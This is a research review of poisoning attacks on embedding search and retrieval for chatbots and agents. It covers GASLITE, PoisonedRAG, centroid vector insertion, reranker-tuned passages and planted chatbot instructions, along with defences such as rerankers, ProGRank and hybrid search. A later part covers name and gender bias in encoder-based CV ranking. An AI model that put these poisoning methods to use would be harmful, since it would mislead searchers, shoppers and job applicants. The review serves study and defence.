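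The attack was also broad, which is the hardest kind to carry out. When Ben-Tov and Sharif aimed GASLITE at known questions, its planted text reached the top ten results every time on the smallest Qwen3 encoder and on Stella, another encoder built from a text generator. When they aimed it at single topics, the Qwen3 model was about as vulnerable as the average older encoder, and Stella was slightly less vulnerable. A system that resists broad poisoning may therefore offer little protection to the target of a smear campaign.

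Li and colleagues can't explain GTE's perfect score, partly because the model's developers haven't published how they trained it. The model may be robust, or HotFlip may have failed to find attack texts that do exist. Inserting the ideal vectors directly, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did for other encoders, would help show which is true. The result also comes from one large model and may not hold for other GTE models.

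How an encoder arranges its vectors may explain some of the differences in how easily encoders are attacked. Some encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts have fairly high similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that crowded encoders such as E5 tended to be easier to attack. In a narrow space, one planted vector can be close to more queries, although the genuine documents are closer too. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between crowding and successful poisoning on MS MARCO (0.91, across seven encoders), but no clear correlation on the other two collections. Neither study establishes that crowding causes the weakness.

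### Vectors at the centre of the collection

Every stored vector has k nearest neighbours, so on average each vector is among the k nearest neighbours of k others. In spaces with many dimensions, that number can vary widely from vector to vector. Some vectors, called hubs, are near neighbours of a huge number of others, and the tendency for hubs to appear is called hubness.

A point at the centre makes an especially good hub. Suppose the vectors are independent random draws from one cloud, and V is their average squared distance from the centre c. For two of them, x and y,

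average of ‖x − y‖² = 2V, while the average of ‖x − c‖² = V

so two vectors are typically about 1.41 times as far from each other as from the centre. In a space with few dimensions this matters little. Distances vary so much there that a vector usually has some neighbour much closer than the centre. With hundreds of dimensions, nearly all the distances are close to the typical one, and the centre can be nearer than every other vector. In simulations in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, a point at the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions and almost always was in 1,000.

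Genuine documents rarely have embeddings near the centre, so little competes with a vector inserted there. The study calls this region a black hole and fills it with malicious vectors. Because the attacker inserts vectors directly instead of writing texts to be embedded, they can easily use the vector that best meets their objective and attach any message to it.

Placing malicious vectors at a single centre works poorly on real collections, because documents on the same topic form clusters and are closer to one another than to the overall centre. Vectors placed there took about 30% of the places in the top ten. The researchers then divided each collection into more than 3,000 clusters and put vectors at the centre of each one, adding 1% as many vectors as the collection already held. The ranges below cover three encoders with exact search.

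| Collection | Vectors inserted | Queries with a malicious result in the top ten | Share of top-ten places taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | About 52,000 | 90–94% | 68–77% |
| Natural Questions | About 27,000 | 70–80% | 47–58% |
| MS MARCO | About 88,000 | 46–72% | 30–55% |

According to the study's summary, malicious vectors take roughly 80% of the places in search results across collections and encoders, but only HotpotQA comes close to that figure. The summary also describes the number of inserted vectors as small. On MS MARCO, however, the attack used about 88,000 vectors, compared with ten passages for GASLITE, though the two attacks have different aims. Many of the inserted vectors are near-copies that fill several places in the same list. An attacker who wanted to appear only once per search could in principle insert one vector per cluster.

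The attacker also needs a way to write to the database. A stolen key is enough if it allows writing, as Qdrant's keys do by default. The attacker can instead publish a ready-made collection of texts and embeddings that includes the malicious vectors, and wait for developers to download it. In tests on three public collections of this kind, at least 93% of queries returned a malicious result in the top ten. Developers who compute their own vectors from the text instead of using the supplied ones would avoid this attack.

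An attacker who can write vectors but can't read the stored ones can estimate good positions for planted vectors by embedding public questions with the same encoder and using the centres of their clusters. This method took more than 30% of the top-ten places in 10 of 14 collections. In several collections it beat the attack based on the stored vectors, because questions tend to lie in a different region from documents and the attacker can locate that region from the public questions. The method did poorly on the four collections whose queries closely resemble their documents, such as one made up of duplicate questions from Quora.

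### Who is harmed when nobody writes an answer

People may see a planted message in search results even if no chatbot repeats it. Zhong and colleagues began each planted passage with a conspiracy theory about the government poisoning people through aircraft trails. With ten such passages in the collection, 59.6% of ordinary questions returned at least one in the top 20 results. This test used Contriever, the easiest target, and many people don't look as far as the twentieth result.

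Sellers who write their own product descriptions can mislead buyers by manipulating search results. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and wrote an advertisement in which they called it "the best phone around" and boasted that it deletes the owner's most important photos. They added ten copies of the advertisement to the MS MARCO collection, along with 200 passages promoting real brands, and tried shopping questions such as which phone has the best battery. The invented brand never appeared in the top ten results. After they optimised the ten passages for the encoder, it appeared there for 76.2% of unseen questions, about as often as the iPhone, which is mentioned in some 115,000 passages in the collection.

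Planted documents can push honest sellers out of the results. In that test the loss was small. The iPhone's visibility fell from 77.5% to 75.0%, and the Google Pixel's fell from 68.8% to 65.0%. A brand with thousands of passages can lose one and still appear through another, but an applicant to a recruitment agency has only one CV. If another applicant adds text to an unsuitable CV that lifts it into the top ten for "nurse with intensive care experience", the nurse who was tenth drops off the list, and neither the nurse nor the recruiter has any reason to notice.

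People who receive recommendations may be even less likely to notice a planted item, because they haven't typed a query to compare the results with. A shop that averages a customer's reviews into one vector, as OpenAI's guide suggests, can recommend the products whose embeddings are closest to that vector. A dishonest seller could then target a product description at the mean of many customers' vectors, just as a poisoner targets the mean of many queries. None of these experiments included a recommendation system, so the size of that risk is unknown. They also measured only whether planted items appeared, not whether anyone believed the message or bought the phone. Most of the figures don't account for splitting, reranking or filtering, any of which may remove a planted document before a user sees it.

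## How well does poisoning survive in full search systems, and what stops it?

Planted documents that fool an encoder often fail in a full search system, where chunking, keyword search and reranking also affect the results. Attacks designed with these steps in mind lose much less of their effectiveness. Operators can make poisoning harder, but the defences tested so far either let many planted documents through or make search slower or worse. There is little evidence of poisoning in live systems.

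### Chunks and rerankers

Many poisoning attacks tune a document as a whole. If the search system then splits it, none of the chunks may have the embedding that the attacker worked for. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measure the loss as

retention = (highest similarity between the query and any chunk) / (similarity between the query and the whole document)

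When planted documents were split into chunks of 128 characters, or roughly 20 words, the best chunk kept a median of about 0.3 of the whole document's score for three published attacks. A document that scored 0.8 as a whole would then have a best chunk scoring 0.24. This is surprisingly low for one of the three, PoisonedRAG, because it copies the target question into the planted document, and a chunk containing the question ought to score well.

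Nie and colleagues ran the three attacks against a retriever alone, then against a system with chunking and a reranker. The rate at which a chatbot gave the attacker's answer fell from 84–96% to 12–37%. Both tests used the same chatbots, so the drop comes from the search steps. The second test added chunking and reranking together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

An attack built for the whole pipeline tunes the text against several chunk sizes and cutting points, and favours passages that make sense alone and score well with a reranker. In the full system, it succeeded on 89 to 96% of questions, compared with 14% for a version tuned only for retrieval. The attacker doesn't need the system's own reranker, only an open model of similar design.

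Chunking may protect real systems less than these tests suggest. The largest chunks tested were 512 characters, or about 130 tokens, while many encoders accept 512 tokens. A short planted passage would often fit whole into a 512-token chunk.

Rerankers are harder to fool because they process the query and the document together. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained one on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. They also appended the user's question to every candidate, so that planted documents gained no advantage from copying it. They planted five documents for each question, and the system returned five documents. The table shows the share of returned documents that were planted, on Natural Questions.

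| Planted text | Retriever alone | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions addressed to a chatbot | 76% | 0.1% |
| A claim that the right answer is out of date (CorruptRAG-AS) | 93% | 1% |
| The question followed by a false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 91% | 24% |
| A plausible passage from a language model, written to suit rerankers | 97% | 56% |
| The same passage with a few characters changed | 96% | 84% |

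The last two rows show Yang and colleagues' own attacks. Changing about five characters per passage raised the share from 56% to 84% when the attacker chose the changes using the system's own reranker, but only to 57% when the attacker used a different reranker. Nearly all of what transfers between rerankers therefore comes from the well-written passage, which anyone with a chatbot could produce, although the paper describes the attack as highly transferable.

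### Large collections

A larger collection holds more genuine documents that can outrank a planted one. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, tested PoisonedRAG on new questions about a topic, using planted documents built from other questions. A planted document appeared in the results for 90.8% of the new questions when the collection had 10,000 documents, and for 9.6% when it had 100,000. For the questions the attacker had used, the rate stayed at 100%.

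A search of a large index checks only part of the collection, so it may also miss a planted document. In a collection of a million documents, this lowered how often another attack, Topic-FlipRAG, reached the results by 17 percentage points on questions the attacker knew. Chen, Wang and Zhang then designed an attack for such indexes. Its planted documents lie near one another as well as near likely questions, so a search that finds one tends to find more. The attack reached the results for over 72% of new questions in a collection of two million documents.

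A large collection protects mainly against attackers who use weaker methods and can't predict how people will word their questions. GASLITE did well on unseen questions in a collection of 8.8 million passages. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) planted one document for each known question, and these documents reached the top ten for 86% of questions in a collection of 100,000 passages and 74% in a collection of 21 million.

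### A security vendor's documentation

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested poisoning on 156,777 public documents from a large network security vendor, using the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 encoder. Its three scenarios covered questions about bypassing VPN controls, bypassing firewall rules and avoiding detection software.

Generic poison, which Thornton had made for other collections with an OpenAI encoder, never appeared in the results. Poison made with the system's own encoder ranked first or second in all three scenarios, and its similarity to the query ranged from 0.74 to 0.79.

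Three successful scenarios show that the attack can work on a collection of this size and kind, but they are weak evidence of how often it works. An attack that succeeds half the time would still succeed in all three scenarios one time in eight. The generic poison's three failures are equally weak evidence that it always fails.

The generic documents lacked the vendor's product names and formatting, and they came from a different encoder than the other poison. Either difference could explain the failure. Thornton calls the case study illustrative. It used a copy of the documents in a test database, so it doesn't show that anyone could poison the vendor's live search.

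### The November 2026 stress test

Sung and colleagues ran their retrieval-only test with 623 queries on two collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents on nutrition and medicine). For each query, they planted up to five documents and recorded whether any reached the top ten (exposure). They varied how much of the query the attacker knew, what text followed it, and whether the attacker targeted one query or all of them.

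The planted documents were crude, and most just repeated the query and added some text, such as an instruction meant for a chatbot. The table shows the results for five planted documents per query, or about 0.1% of the collection. Ranking quality is measured by nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top.

| Search method | Exposure, SciFact | Ranking quality, SciFact | Exposure, NFCorpus | Ranking quality, NFCorpus |
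|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 100% | 0.662 → 0.255 | 88% | 0.308 → 0.181 |
| LSA (an older kind of text vector) | 100% | 0.295 → 0.119 | 82% | 0.221 → 0.131 |
| BM25 and LSA combined | 100% | 0.465 → 0.183 | 91% | 0.267 → 0.160 |
| BGE-small (a modern encoder) | 100% | 0.713 → 0.271 | 99% | 0.345 → 0.205 |

BM25, a keyword-based ranking method, resisted Zhong and colleagues' poisoned passages, but those passages were designed to target many queries at once. A document that repeats a single query word for word would score very high for that query in keyword search.

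Attackers seldom know the exact query, so Sung and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker knew only some of the words in each query. They used the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight meaningful words. A planted document reached the top ten of the combined search for 39.5% of these queries when the attacker had two random words, and for 89.5% when the attacker had four.

When the attacker targeted every query at once, planted documents made up 22 to 31% of the collection, and documents written for one query also appeared in the results for others. On NFCorpus, planted documents took an average of seven of the top ten places under LSA.

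Reordering the results for variety didn't keep poisoned documents out. The method, maximal marginal relevance, moves documents down if they resemble others already on the list, so it can remove four of five near-copies and still leave one. It improved ranking quality slightly, but exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus.

A filter that rejected documents containing nearly all of the query's words removed every document that copied the full query. On clean data, it lowered ranking quality only slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440. It halved ranking quality on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134, because queries there average only 2.5 meaningful words and many good documents contain them all. The same filter missed most of the SciFact documents that used only four words of the query. A stricter setting removed nearly all of these but made search almost useless on both collections.

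These figures are close to a worst case because the collections are small and the attacker writes documents for each test query. Sung and colleagues also didn't test a reranking model, which did the most to stop copied questions in Yang and colleagues' tests.

### Controlling who adds documents

Limits on who may add documents work regardless of how convincing the poisoned text is. Guardrails on queries don't help, because the person searching has done nothing wrong. A company that searches only its own manuals can restrict uploads to a few staff and give its search page a read-only key. A recruitment agency has to accept CVs from strangers, but it can allow one CV per verified applicant and prevent applicants from adding to any other collection.

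In the combined search that Sung and colleagues tested, limiting the attacker to one planted document did little to keep it out of the top results. It reached the top ten for 100% of SciFact queries and 89% of NFCorpus queries, almost the same as with five. The limit did reduce damage to the rest of the list, since ranking quality on SciFact was 0.328 with one planted document and 0.183 with five.

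Provenance records show who supplied each document, when, and through which account. They don't keep poison out, but after finding one planted document, staff can use them to remove everything else from the same source and check which searches it affected. The software must attach the record to every chunk so that the chunks can still be traced after the document is split. Tracing poison without such records is slower. Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) note in *ProGRank* that methods for doing so often need access to the whole collection and run offline.

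Both controls depend on knowing who the contributor is. Someone with a stolen account gets past the limit and leaves a misleading record. Strict checks also delay or exclude honest contributors, which matters on a site that relies on public contributions. None of the experiments described here measured how much either control reduces poisoning.

### Hybrid search

Hybrid search gives each document a combined score:

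score = α × (vector similarity) + (1 − α) × (BM25 score)

Hybrid search combines vector and keyword scores, which may help against poisoning because a text tuned for an encoder may lack the words that people type. Thornton tested 50 attacks on about 68,000 questions and answers from a computer security forum, rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query so that α set the weight of each. Each attack planted two documents and counted as retrieved only if both reached the top five. This happened in 38% of attacks with vectors alone and in none with hybrid search, at any of three values of α.

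That result depends on the attacker ignoring keywords. When Thornton tuned the poison for both the keyword and vector parts of the score, both documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks. The paper reports a success rate of only 20 to 44% because it also requires the documents to stay out of most unrelated searches. By that stricter measure, attacks on vector-only search had succeeded just 6% of the time. An attacker who plans for hybrid search may do better than one who attacks vectors alone, although the collection in the later test had only 2,000 documents and was probably easier to poison.

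Hybrid search also made no difference on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, where the original attacks put both documents in the top five every time. Thornton recommends giving keywords at least half the weight, but the attacks tuned for both parts of hybrid search did best when keywords had the most weight.

Other results fit this explanation. In Qian's tests, hybrid search lowered the share of questions with a planted document in the top ten only from 84.6% to 79.2%. Qian's attack starts from a genuine passage on the subject, so the planted document already contains many of the query's words. Sung and colleagues' copied queries contain all of them. Hybrid search is still worth using where it suits the collection because it defeats poison made of nonsense tokens, but Thornton didn't measure its effect on ordinary search quality.

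### Rerankers and ProGRank

Adding an ordinary reranker to Qian's system lowered the planted documents' reach from 84.6% to 73.2% and took an extra 0.12 seconds per query. A larger reranker lowered it to 68.4% and took 0.34 seconds. Combining hybrid search with the smaller reranker lowered it to 67.3%. An attacker who planned for both raised it to 71.6%, but needed 51 minutes per document instead of 15. The extra time gives some protection against someone who wants to plant thousands of documents.

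ProGRank reranks documents by testing whether a high similarity score is fragile. A document tuned to match a query may owe its score to a few tokens, so its match should change more than a genuine document's when some of the text is missing. The method works as follows:

1. It takes a query and a candidate passage and repeats the comparison 20 times, each time randomly hiding some tokens or switching off parts of the encoder.
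2. In each run r, it computes a gradient gᵣ, a vector that records how the similarity would respond to small changes in a few of the encoder's parameters.
3. It checks whether the gradients agree and lowers the passage's score if they don't.

One of its two tests for agreement is

consistency = ‖average of the gᵣ‖ / √(average of ‖gᵣ‖²)

If two runs both give the gradient (1, 0), consistency is 1 and there is no penalty. If they give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), so consistency drops to 0.71 and the penalty is −log(0.71), or about 0.35. The other test penalises passages whose gradients are sometimes far from the average. Both penalties count most for passages with high similarity, since less similar ones wouldn't reach the top results.

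Yin and colleagues tested a defence called ProGRank against three poisoning attacks. Without a defence, the system gave the attacker's answer to 76 to 91% of questions, depending on the collection. With ProGRank, a language model acting as judge found no successful attacks. Attacks designed to evade ProGRank succeeded 2 to 3% of the time.

ProGRank is slow, taking 4.7 seconds on average to answer a question, compared with 0.9 seconds for GRADA, an earlier reranking defence that let 3 to 8% of attacks through. GRADA may be the better choice for many operators. On clean questions, ProGRank lowered the score for correct answers from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA but raised it slightly on Natural Questions, by less than the variation between runs.

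These tests used only 50 genuine passages per question. In a collection of millions, another method would have to choose the candidates first, and Yin and colleagues leave that for later work. They also don't claim that all poison is fragile. A plausible passage that a language model writes without tuning may be as stable as a genuine one, and Yang and colleagues found that such passages do well against ordinary rerankers.

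### Filters for odd text

Some filters flag text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, so that the operator can remove it. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains that adding tokens to get a document retrieved tends to make it read strangely, which raises its perplexity. Qian found that filters and human reviewers catch crude poison far more often than fluent poison.

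Filters that remove odd text harm honest writers whose text is unusual. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports that in a collection of financial texts, the planted passages were on average more fluent than the genuine ones, so such a filter would have missed the planted passages and removed genuine ones. In a recruitment system, the same filter might reject CVs that are full of abbreviations or written in a second language.

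Rewording the user's query before searching, so that it no longer closely matches the poison, also has a limited effect. It cut the share of places taken by Yang and colleagues' strongest attack from 84% to 74%.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

No source discussed here confirms a case in which someone harmed users of a live search or recommendation service by planting text crafted to target its encoder. This is at most weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because users can seldom notice poisoning and a company that discovers it has little reason to announce it.

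*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) used experiments to estimate how poisoning could affect AI agents that search the web and write reports when they are asked about medical supplements. After a draft appeared, moderators of Reddit forums on these supplements said that bad actors were already trying such attacks. Their statement doesn't establish how often the attempts worked or whether anyone took bad advice.

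The clearest result from live search tools comes from an experiment reported by Southern (2026) in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, so their search systems must have found the posts. Posts on other topics mostly failed. An invented concept is an unusually easy target because no genuine documents compete with the planted ones.

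*Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how criminals use manipulated rankings, hacked sites and fraudulent advertisements to get malware, phishing and scam pages into prominent places in ordinary web search results. This shows that people have the motive and the means to plant pages, but not that they exploit embeddings.

The evidence is even weaker for recommendation systems. *AlignPoison* (2026) simulated attacks on recommenders built from generative models, using public datasets rather than a deployed service or real users.

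## Does similarity search treat people and sources unequally?

Similarity search can rank a CV below an otherwise identical one because of the name at the top. It can also rank a human-written passage below a machine-written one with the same meaning. Experiments have produced both effects, but their size varies between encoders, and their direction has reversed when researchers changed the names or the training data. The size of these effects in real hiring is much less certain.

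### Why a small shift matters

A name or a pronoun slightly changes a document's vector. If it moves the vector by δ, the document's similarity to a query q changes by about q · δ. A shift towards the query raises the document in the ranking, a shift away from it lowers the document, and a shift at a right angle to it has no effect on the score.

Suppose two equally large groups of applicants have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, and group A's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher than group B's. The curves overlap almost completely. A random member of A outscores a random member of B only 56% of the time. But the gap is much wider among the few people a recruiter sees:

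| Applicants selected | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| Top 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| Top 1% | 1.26% | 0.74% | 0.59 |

A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Here the same encoder meets that threshold if the recruiter takes half the applicants, but falls below it if the recruiter takes a tenth.

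Scores for real CVs can be close together. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* that CVs from the advertised occupation scored on average only 0.044 higher than CVs from other occupations. If a name lowered a CV's score by 0.005, it would cancel about a ninth of that advantage.

### How gender reaches the score

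In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) traced the effect of gendered words through five encoders. They used 118 gender-neutral queries, each with documents in male, female and neutral versions. They ran an encoder on two versions of a document, then reran it on the lower-scoring one with one internal value replaced by the corresponding value from the higher-scoring one. If the score rose most of the way to that of the higher-scoring version, that value accounted for much of the difference between the two scores.

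The difference was already present in the vectors that the encoder assigns to individual words, before its first layer. In four of the five encoders, a few attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens) in the last layers then carried most of it to the final vector. The same heads helped match words in the query with words in the document. Switching them off to remove gender may therefore make search worse, but the researchers didn't measure by how much.

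Training can also strengthen the effect of gender. In *CONFIT V2*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on real hiring decisions, with and without the applicants' gender in the CVs. Men filled 75.6% of the places in the top ten when gender was included, compared with 70.4% when it was left out.

### Do word associations predict rankings?

Many bias tests use single words and no ranking. A simple association score for an occupation w is

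association(w) = cos(w, woman) − cos(w, man)

where each word stands for its embedding. Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, calculated such scores for several dozen occupations with nine models. "Nurse" was usually closer to the female words and "captain" to the male ones, but the models often disagreed. The results also depended on the words chosen. An encoder from the company Cohere placed "lawyer" closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy".

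With Llama 2, every occupation was closer to the female words, including "construction worker". This may have more to do with where the model places the word "woman" than with how it represents construction workers, since the vector for "woman" may be a hub, meaning that it is close to many other vectors. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) partly avoids this problem by comparing two sets of words, such as careers and family roles, so that a shift common to both cancels out.

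Even WEAT is a poor guide to what happens in use. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared its scores with unequal error rates in several applications and languages. The two were positively correlated only in very restricted settings, and in many cases they were unrelated or moved in opposite directions. The paper didn't test CV search, where a link may exist. But WEAT tests isolated words, so it can't measure how much a name, one word among hundreds in a CV, moves the whole document towards a particular job advertisement.

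### The same CV under different names

Wilson and Caliskan tested rankings directly, using 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different first names on otherwise identical CVs, using names that people associate with Black men, Black women, White men or White women. The surname was always Williams. Three encoders, all built from the text generator Mistral-7B, scored the CVs against each job. For each of the 27 combinations of encoder and occupation, the researchers tested whether the groups had equal shares of the top 10% of CVs.

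The table converts their percentages into numbers of tests.

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| White women and White men | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| All men and all women | 14 | 3 | 10 |

The best-known result is that White names were favoured in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. The paper reports 27 tests, but 8.6% of 27 is 2.3, so these percentages must come from a different number of tests (81 would nearly fit). The figures in the table do correspond to whole numbers of tests.

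The 85.1% is a share of tests, not applicants. A statistically significant result shows which group did better, but not by how much. With hundreds of near-identical CVs in each shortlist, even a modest gap can be significant. For accountants, one encoder gave White names an advantage of about 10%.

### What the names were measuring

Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When they matched the names for frequency, the result reversed, with Black names favoured in 14 of 27 tests and White names in 6. An encoder may therefore favour common names in general, but *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that the experiment can't show whether social associations, name frequency or something else is responsible.

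Matching names by frequency is also imperfect, because the lists include May, Hope and Virginia, whose counts presumably include uses as a month, an ordinary noun and a US state. The true cause matters for fixing an encoder, but if encoders penalise names that are rare in the training text, and Black applicants more often have such names, those applicants still lose places.

The name also had more influence in a short document. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each CV, which could be up to 1,300 tokens long, to a name and a job title, the number of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 17 to 23. All the added differences favoured women. The experiment didn't test systems that split CVs into short chunks, but such a system might place the name in only one chunk, where its effect could be strong, and leave the others unaffected.

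The results don't fit the idea that encoders simply apply job stereotypes. One encoder favoured women for engineering jobs in a category where women hold only 15.4% of US posts. A word test that found "engineer" close to "man" would have predicted the opposite.

Tests on chatbots can't establish whether encoders treat people equally. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen generative models on yes-or-no decisions about applicants, and only one, GPT-3.5-turbo, significantly favoured men. Claude 3 Haiku approved women 5.8 percentage points more often than men. The paper suggests that training chatbots to behave well may have shifted their preferences. Developers can build an encoder without such training, so a company that has tested its chatbot still needs to test its search model.

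### How large was the disadvantage?

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the 2024 data to measure the size of the disparity. For each shortlist of 50 from one encoder, they compared the selection rates of White men and Black men by dividing the lower rate by the higher. The ratio averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.042 to 1. It was below 0.8 in 55% of shortlists and below 0.666 in 21%.

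Chance alone would put the average ratio below 1, because the ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher one. If someone filled each of the 50 places by tossing a fair coin, the average ratio would be about 0.81, and 48% of shortlists would fall below 0.8. The real average is slightly worse. The coin toss is only a rough comparison, because these shortlists contain copies of the same CV under different names. Shuffling the names among the copies and recalculating the ratio would give a better one.

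Wilson and colleagues describe a ratio of 0.666, or 20 places against 30, as the threshold for statistical significance. But a standard chi-square test on 50 places requires a split at least as uneven as 18 against 32, a ratio of 0.56. Their wider complaint is still sound, because 21 of the 28 sets of results they reviewed on bias in hiring tools included no measure of how much the results varied.

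### When is a difference a bias?

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) audited six encoders on 99,000 biographies from 28 professions. It measured the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession and treated lower similarity as more bias. The score of E5-Base, a multilingual encoder, fell from 0.776 to 0.599 after knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. Yadav concludes that distillation increased bias.

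The measure can't support that conclusion. For vectors of length 1, the average similarity between the two groups is

m̄ · f̄

where m̄ is the average of the men's vectors and f̄ the average of the women's. The gap between their average scores on a job query q is

q · (m̄ − f̄)

These can point in opposite directions. Take the query (1, 0) and two imaginary encoders:

| | Men's average | Women's average | Similarity between groups | Men's score | Women's score |
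|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.7, −0.2) | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Encoder 2 | (0.8, 0) | (0.7, 0) | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The second encoder is less biased by Yadav's measure, although only that encoder puts women at a disadvantage for this job. A useless encoder that gave every biography the same vector would get a perfect score. The measure also falls when an encoder spreads all biographies further apart, even if men and women have identical averages.

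Some differences between biographies are also relevant to the job. If the women physicians in a collection are more often paediatricians and the men more often surgeons, a good encoder should reflect that. A fair test would compare biographies with the same qualifications, or check whether equally suitable people are ranked equally.

Yadav partly recognises the problem. When Yadav shifted the vectors to make their average zero, or removed their main shared directions, the difference between the distilled encoder and the original became unstable and sometimes reversed. Yadav therefore bases the conclusion on a second benchmark, StereoSet, which compares stereotyped sentence completions with anti-stereotyped ones. Distillation raised the score for stereotypes about professions from 0.002 to 0.013, but lowered the score for race from 0.009 to about zero. Yadav didn't test any rankings in the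 audit.

Whether Yu and colleagues found unequal treatment depends on what counts as a fair share. Men made up 72% of the CVs in their data that gave a gender. One encoder filled 70.4% of top-ten places with men, which is far from an equal split but close to men's share of the pool. The version trained with gender, at 75.6%, was the only one of the four that gave men more than their share of the pool. Only about 15% of the CVs stated a gender. The balance also differed between industries, so gaps in particular jobs may not show up in an overall figure.

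### Removing names and other cues

Removing names would have eliminated every disparity in Wilson and Caliskan's experiment, because the CVs were otherwise identical. But real CVs contain other clues, such as schools, places and choice of words. Wilson and Caliskan cite earlier research in which women's CVs more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered", and men's more often used words like "repaired" and "competed".

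Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, measured how much information about gender remains after names, pronouns and titles are removed from applicants' biographies. They tested nine encoders on short biographies of 24,000 synthetic applicants. A classifier identified the applicant's gender correctly 97 to 99.5% of the time with the original biographies and 75 to 80% of the time with the edited ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier also used details such as education and experience, so some of the remaining accuracy may have come from those details rather than the embeddings.

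Being able to predict gender doesn't prove that it affects a ranking, so the researchers also trained models to score applicants. They deliberately used training scores that were biased against women, as past hiring decisions might be, and kept a set of unbiased scores for checking the results. They compared removing the cues with adversarial training, which works as follows:

1. Shared layers turn the embedding and the applicant's other details into a new vector.
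2. One branch of the network predicts the applicant's score from that vector, and another predicts the applicant's gender.
3. Training improves both branches, but reverses the gender branch's signal before it reaches the shared layers. Those layers therefore learn to make gender harder to predict.

The combined loss is

loss = score error + λ × gender error

with the sign of the second part reversed for the shared layers. A larger λ removes more gender information, and possibly more useful information with it.

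The table shows the published results averaged over the nine encoders. The best applicants are the top 100 by the unbiased scores, and the percentages imply that these were 51 women and 49 men. Balance compares the numbers of women and men in the model's own top 100 by dividing the smaller number by the larger, so 1 means equal numbers.

| Method | Best women found | Best men found | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
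| Neither | 40% | 93% | 0.28 |
| Adversarial training | 61% | 91% | 0.55 |
| Cues removed | 66% | 82% | 0.75 |
| Both | 69% | 88% | 0.76 |

Removing the cues added about 13 of the best women to the top 100 and dropped about 6 of the best men, so the list became more accurate as well as more balanced. Both could improve because the training scores were wrong in a known direction. A company that could compare the new model only with its own past decisions would find more disagreement and might mistake that for a loss of accuracy.

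Adversarial training helped a good deal when the cues were still in the text. After the cues were removed, it helped the models find a few more of the best applicants of both sexes but did not consistently improve the balance between them. These results come from synthetic applicants and from models with layers trained on top of embeddings, and a system that ranks CVs by cosine similarity alone has no such layers to retrain.

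### Choosing or adjusting the encoder

Choosing a different encoder is simple, but no encoder was best in every test. In Wilson and Caliskan's study, only GritLM favoured women over men in any occupation, but it favoured White women over Black women in every occupation. In the synthetic recruitment test, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small had the best balance after the removal of cues, at 0.92, but this fell to 0.67 when the researchers added adversarial training. Small differences between encoders mean little in this test because there were 51 women among the best applicants, so finding one more changes the result by two percentage points. An employer would have to test the encoders on its own kind of jobs and CVs.

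Better training examples may improve fairness without making search worse. When Yu and colleagues added harder negative examples (CVs that nearly fit a job), men's share of the top ten fell from 70.4% to 66.7%. In a separate comparison, the same change slightly improved the search for suitable CVs. They suggest that gender is less useful for telling apart two CVs that both nearly fit. They don't report how much the shares vary between training runs.

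Researchers can also adjust an encoder while it runs. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff added a "gender direction", the average difference between male and female versions of the same text, to an encoder's internal values. Adding it at the attention heads shifted scores towards whichever gender they chose. Adding it to the word vectors shrank the gap in both directions, which may mean only that it disturbed the vectors. They tested this on 100 documents and didn't measure the effect on search quality.

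### Re-ranking for balance

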